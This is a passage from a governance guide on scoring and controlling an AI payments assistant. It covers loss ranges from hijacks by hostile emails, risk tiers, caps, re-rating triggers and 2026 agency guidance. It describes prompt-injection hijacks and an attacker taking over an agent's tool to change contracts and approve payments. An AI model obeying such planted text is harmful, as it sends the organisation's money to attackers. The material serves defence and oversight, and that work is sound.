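For the current assistant, the company could report: "Attacks cost an average of €12,000 to €1.2 million a year if a hijack lasts a full working day. Mistakes add about €2,000 a year. The low figure is for an attacker who sends known attacks, and the high figure is for one who adapts." This range is more useful than €240,000 alone because it shows readers how much the cost depends on the attacker.

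Some decisions are the same across the whole range. The daily cap saves €11,500 a year at the low end and €1.15 million at the high end. If it costs less than €11,500 a year to run, the company should add it without waiting for a better estimate.

The range is still too narrow if several terms get worse together. An attacker skilled enough to hijack the assistant 10% of the time may also get 40% of hijacks past the rule on supplier accounts instead of 20%. The loss would then be €2.4 million a year. The company should calculate such a case separately instead of assuming that only one term can change.

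A year without losses would tell the company little about which end of the range is right. Assuming each hijack leads to one payment and each email succeeds or fails independently, the chance of a year without losses is about 61% if 10% of hostile emails work, and more than 99% if 0.1% do. The company could learn more by planting 300 hostile emails in a test copy of the assistant. If those emails were as good as a real attacker's, about 30 would work at a 10% rate, and probably none would at 0.1%.

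## Using a score to decide what an agent may do

The company now has ratings, a score and a range of yearly losses for the payments assistant. It still has to decide whether the assistant may go on paying invoices by itself. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Set limits that apply whatever the agent scores.
2. Put the agent in a tier.
3. Require the controls attached to that tier.
4. Have a named person accept the risk that remains.
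5. Record the individual ratings next to the total.

The company should first ask whether the job needs an agent. IMDA points out that software with fixed rules suits some tasks better. If most invoices arrive in one format, an ordinary program could match and pay them, and a sentence hidden in an email would not affect it.

### Limits that no score can offset

Hard limits apply to every agent, so low ratings elsewhere can't offset a dangerous power. The company might decide that no agent may change a supplier's bank details, give itself more access or edit its own logs. The last two powers appear in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The payments assistant has none of these powers, so it passes.

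IMDA gives a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, as one example of limits enforced outside the model. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources sets which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware then blocks anything outside those limits. The limits apply to only one run, so someone has to reconsider them every month.

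### From a tier to required controls

A tier is useful only if it determines what the company does. Dayos, an automation company in another of IMDA's examples, uses tiers for an agent that handles internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
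|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms, with regular audits of a sample |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems | Find the cause and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, new software on live systems | Nothing |

None of the three criteria covers who can send a request. Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, but an impostor who got past the identity checks could confirm the reset as the user and copy data before anyone reversed it. An exposure rating would have drawn attention to this risk.

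The payments company could use the following tiers, which are only an example:

| Tier | Ratings | What the company requires |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Privilege 1 or 2 | A named owner, a log and a yearly review |
| Medium | Privilege 3, or privilege 4 or 5 with autonomy 1 or 2 | Also a timed drill for stopping the agent |
| High | Privilege 4 or 5 with autonomy 3 or more | Also a test with adaptive attackers, an automatic stop and a director's signature |

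The payments assistant rates 4 for both factors, so it is in the high tier. A cap of €100,000 a day would lower its privilege rating to 3 and move it to the medium tier.

Exposure doesn't affect these tiers, so the payroll agent can't get a lower one just because outsiders can't easily reach it. One reason to keep the individual ratings is that exposure can still add a control. For example, the company could use planted text to test any agent rated 3 or more for exposure, whatever its tier.

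### Who accepts the remaining risk

Some risk remains even with every control in place, and IMDA asks organisations to decide whether they can tolerate it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wants policies to define who owns the risk. For the payments assistant, the head of finance would be a better owner than the security team, because the finance department benefits from the assistant and would bear the loss.

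That person needs to see more than a score of 13.3. OpenAI suggests looking at the "maximum completed effect", the worst outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make another independent decision. For the payments assistant, that is a loss of €2.4 million in a day. Many people who saw that figure would ask for the daily cap before signing.

The signed record should also include the five ratings, the evidence for each, the model version and an expiry date.

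### Why a total doesn't choose the fix

In a pure product, halving any factor halves the score. The payments assistant's product of 80 falls to 40 if either its autonomy rating or its privilege rating drops from 4 to 2, so the product can't be used to choose between the two changes. Lowering autonomy to 2 means that a clerk confirms all 10,000 payments a year. Lowering privilege to 2 means that staff could reverse any damage within a day, which is hard to guarantee for an agent that sends money.

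The chain is more useful because it separates the €500 a year lost to attacks, at one payment per hijack, from the €2,000 lost to mistakes. Fewer hostile emails would reduce only the losses from attacks, while reversing more bad payments, or making each one smaller, would reduce both kinds of loss.

The company is considering three fixes. (All the costs are invented, and a clerk's time costs €40 an hour.)

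- **Accept email only from verified suppliers.** This cuts hostile emails from 50 a year to five. A clerk spends 20 hours a year verifying addresses, and new suppliers wait longer for their first payment.
- **Hold payments overnight.** The clerk can cancel more bad payments after the evening check, so the share reversed rises from 50% to 75%. Suppliers get their money a day later, and the company loses €300 a year in discounts for early payment.
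- **Lower the limit per payment to €1,000.** Each bad payment then costs a fifth as much. A clerk has to approve another 2,500 payments a year, or ten every working day, which takes 125 hours.

| Fix | Score | Yearly loss, one payment per hijack | Yearly loss, full day per hijack | Yearly cost of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | €2,500 | €242,000 | €0 |
| Verified suppliers only | 8.0 | €2,050 | €26,000 | €800 |
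| Overnight hold | 13.3 | €1,250 | €121,000 | €300 |
| €1,000 limit | 13.3 | €500 | €48,400 | €5,000 |

If each hijack leads to one payment, the only fix that improves the score is the one that prevents the least loss. Accepting email only from verified suppliers lowers the exposure rating from 5 to 3 and cuts the score by 40%, but it reduces the loss by only 18%. The lower limit cuts the loss by 80% without changing the score, because an attacker could still take €480,000 in a day, which keeps the privilege rating at 4. The overnight hold halves the loss but also leaves the score unchanged, because reversing 75% of bad payments isn't enough to raise the monitoring rating from 2 to 3.

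The fix that leaves the lowest loss isn't necessarily the best value. If each hijack leads to one payment, the €1,000 limit saves €2,000 a year but costs €5,000, and only the overnight hold saves more than it costs. If each hijack lasts a full day, all three fixes are worth their cost, and accepting email only from verified suppliers is the best single choice.

The figures for the lower limit are also optimistic, because they are based on the clerk catching every bad payment above €1,000 and on every mistake costing the full limit. Most of the assistant's invoices are for less than €1,000, so a lower limit would save less on mistakes than the table shows.

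The company can't add the savings from the three fixes together, because each fix reduces only the loss that the others leave. With one payment per hijack, the fixes would save €450, €1,250 and €2,000 if used separately. Those savings add up to €3,700, which is more than the whole loss. Used together, the fixes would save €2,295 and leave a loss of €205.

Some drawbacks of controls are hard to measure in euros. OpenAI warns that controls that get in the way of legitimate work can push people towards less supervised tools. If approvals take too long, for example, a buyer might ask a supplier to split a €3,000 invoice into four smaller ones that need no approval.

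### When to rate again

Five kinds of change should lead to a new rating:

| Change | Example for the payments assistant | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | It can email receipts to suppliers | Privilege, because it could now email the ledger to anyone |
| Wider permission | The limit rises from €5,000 to €50,000 | Privilege |
| New data source | It opens links in suppliers' emails | Exposure |
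| New model | The company switches to a newer model | Every test result that depended on the old model |
| Longer unattended run | The clerk reads the log weekly instead of daily | Monitoring, because up to €12 million could go out between checks |

The company may not know about a change. OpenAI gives the example of a connector (software that links an agent to another service) that could only read data until an update let it make changes. OpenAI recommends blocking such new actions until the person responsible for the connector has reviewed them.

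IMDA adds other triggers, such as unusual behaviour and new regulations, and matches the depth of the review to the change. Refining a prompt may need only a light review, while a new model or more autonomy may need a full one. But even a small edit to a prompt can remove a limit that exists only there, such as a sentence telling the assistant not to pay foreign accounts.

People's behaviour can also change while the agent stays the same. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. Very few rejections or very fast responses may mean reviewers have stopped reading the requests.

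### How an agent drifts into a higher tier

Suppose the company had started with a more cautious version of the payments assistant and relaxed it over a year.

| Version | Autonomy | Privilege | Exposure | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk signs off each day's payments, the daily cap is €80,000, and only verified suppliers can email | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| The clerk approves only payments above €5,000 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 36 |
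| The assistant also opens links to invoices on the web | 4 | 3 | 4 | 48 |
| The daily cap rises to €120,000 for the end of the year | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| Anyone can email the assistant, so that new suppliers get paid sooner | 4 | 4 | 5 | 80 |

Each change had a sensible business reason and raised no rating by more than one step, but together the changes almost tripled the product of the ratings. The higher cap also moved the assistant from the medium tier to the high tier, which requires a test with adaptive attackers. Reviewers who compared each version only with the previous one might never notice that the assistant needed that test.

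After each change, the company should therefore compare the agent with the last version that received a full review. An expiry date also helps, because it forces a review even if nobody considers any of the changes important.

An agent can also become more dangerous without changing. In a scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only when it deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over one of the agent's minor tools and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they show a trusted agent's actions. The organisation should have rated the agent again when other agents began to depend on it.

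### Official guidance in 2026

Government bodies also want stronger controls for riskier agents, but they describe the risk in different ways.

| Guidance | Factors it names | How it uses them |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA | For impact: tolerance for error, sensitive data, outside systems, range of actions and reversibility. For likelihood: autonomy, task complexity, outside systems, outside providers and system complexity | An organisation weighs the risk against the benefits, then sets limits and judges what remains |
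| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | Impact, likelihood and reversibility of each action | An organisation classifies actions and applies suitable safeguards |
| Singapore's Cyber Security Agency | Capabilities and autonomy, with threat modelling | An organisation maps the agent's workflow to find where attackers could get in |

The first two give no formula for combining their factors. The third is an addendum to CSA Singapore's existing guidelines on AI security. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA's Addendum on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists autonomy and threat modelling among the additions to the usual risk assessment. In its announcement, *CSA Releases An Addendum To Support System Owners In Securing Agentic AI*, the agency mentions mapping workflows and promises examples at different levels of autonomy.

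CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the six agencies' guidance on May 1. That guidance is the strictest about what agents should do. It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and having a person approve high-impact actions in advance. An assistant that could lose €2.4 million in a day would be hard to justify under that advice. IMDA is more flexible. It lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, but also accepts limits like the assistant's, with approval required only above a set amount.

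Leaving out the arithmetic avoids the false precision of a total, but people can still disagree about what words such as "high-impact" mean. One assessor might apply that term to any payment, and another only to payments above €5,000. A company that follows either document should therefore write down its own thresholds in euros.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre also suggests letting several agents jointly approve moderate-stakes actions, and adding a person when the stakes are high. A company should test joint approval before relying on it, because mutual review did not reliably help the agent teams studied by Srinivasan and colleagues.

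The six agencies recommend giving agents more autonomy in stages and taking it back after failures. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, introduced coding agents in stages. In the first phase, only its own staff could use them, on low-risk systems and without connections to external tools. GovTech built central logging and tested its new controls before opening the next phase to other agencies.

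### Google's self-assessment

Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* is a short questionnaire about two risks: actions that the user didn't intend and leaks of sensitive data. Its seven questions cover:

- a separate identity for the agent, with limited access;
- records of what it does;
- human oversight;
- a model with built-in protections;
- rules on what its tools may do;
- screening of inputs and outputs;
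- tests with prompt injection.

The tool's report sorts these defences into those already in place and those that need consideration, but doesn't give a score. Google describes the tool as a way to start conversations and guide further research.

The questionnaire is a quick way to find a missing defence, but it doesn't measure how well the defences work. The payments company could answer yes to the question about testing because it has tried a fixed set of planted emails, even though it hasn't tested the agent against an attacker who adapts. The questions also don't cover how much money is at stake, so the answers would be the same for a €500 limit and a €50,000 one.

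### Deciding one kind of action at a time

A security autonomy matrix is a table that records how much an agent may do by itself. Each row covers one workflow and sets a separate level of freedom for reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. The five levels run from a person doing everything to the agent acting alone with later audits. The row also lists who is accountable, where someone can approve or undo an action, what harm could still happen, and the events and date that reopen the decision.

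The payments assistant could read the mailbox and ledger on its own, and pay up to €5,000 to accounts already on a supplier's record. It would not be allowed to send messages. If an action is of two kinds, the stricter level applies. A bank transfer with a free-text reference is both spending and sending, because the text leaves the company, so the assistant couldn't make one at all. The company could fix this by having the payment tool, rather than the assistant, fill in the invoice number as the reference. It would not have found this problem from a single score for the assistant.

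The matrix also has a rule that if an agent reads text from outsiders, its costly or hard-to-reverse actions should need advance approval or tighter limits. For the payments assistant, the company could choose the €100,000 daily cap instead of 10,000 approvals a year.

A company gives an agent more freedom based on its record, for example after three months without errors. Such a record is weak evidence that the agent can resist attacks, because even an agent that is easy to hijack may go a year without causing a loss. The company should therefore also require a good result in an attack test.

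When a row expires, the agent needs approval for every action until the accountable person renews the row. This encourages prompt renewal but would give the payments clerk at least 40 extra requests a day. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of requests grew, so if renewal is likely to take weeks, the company may be safer pausing the assistant.
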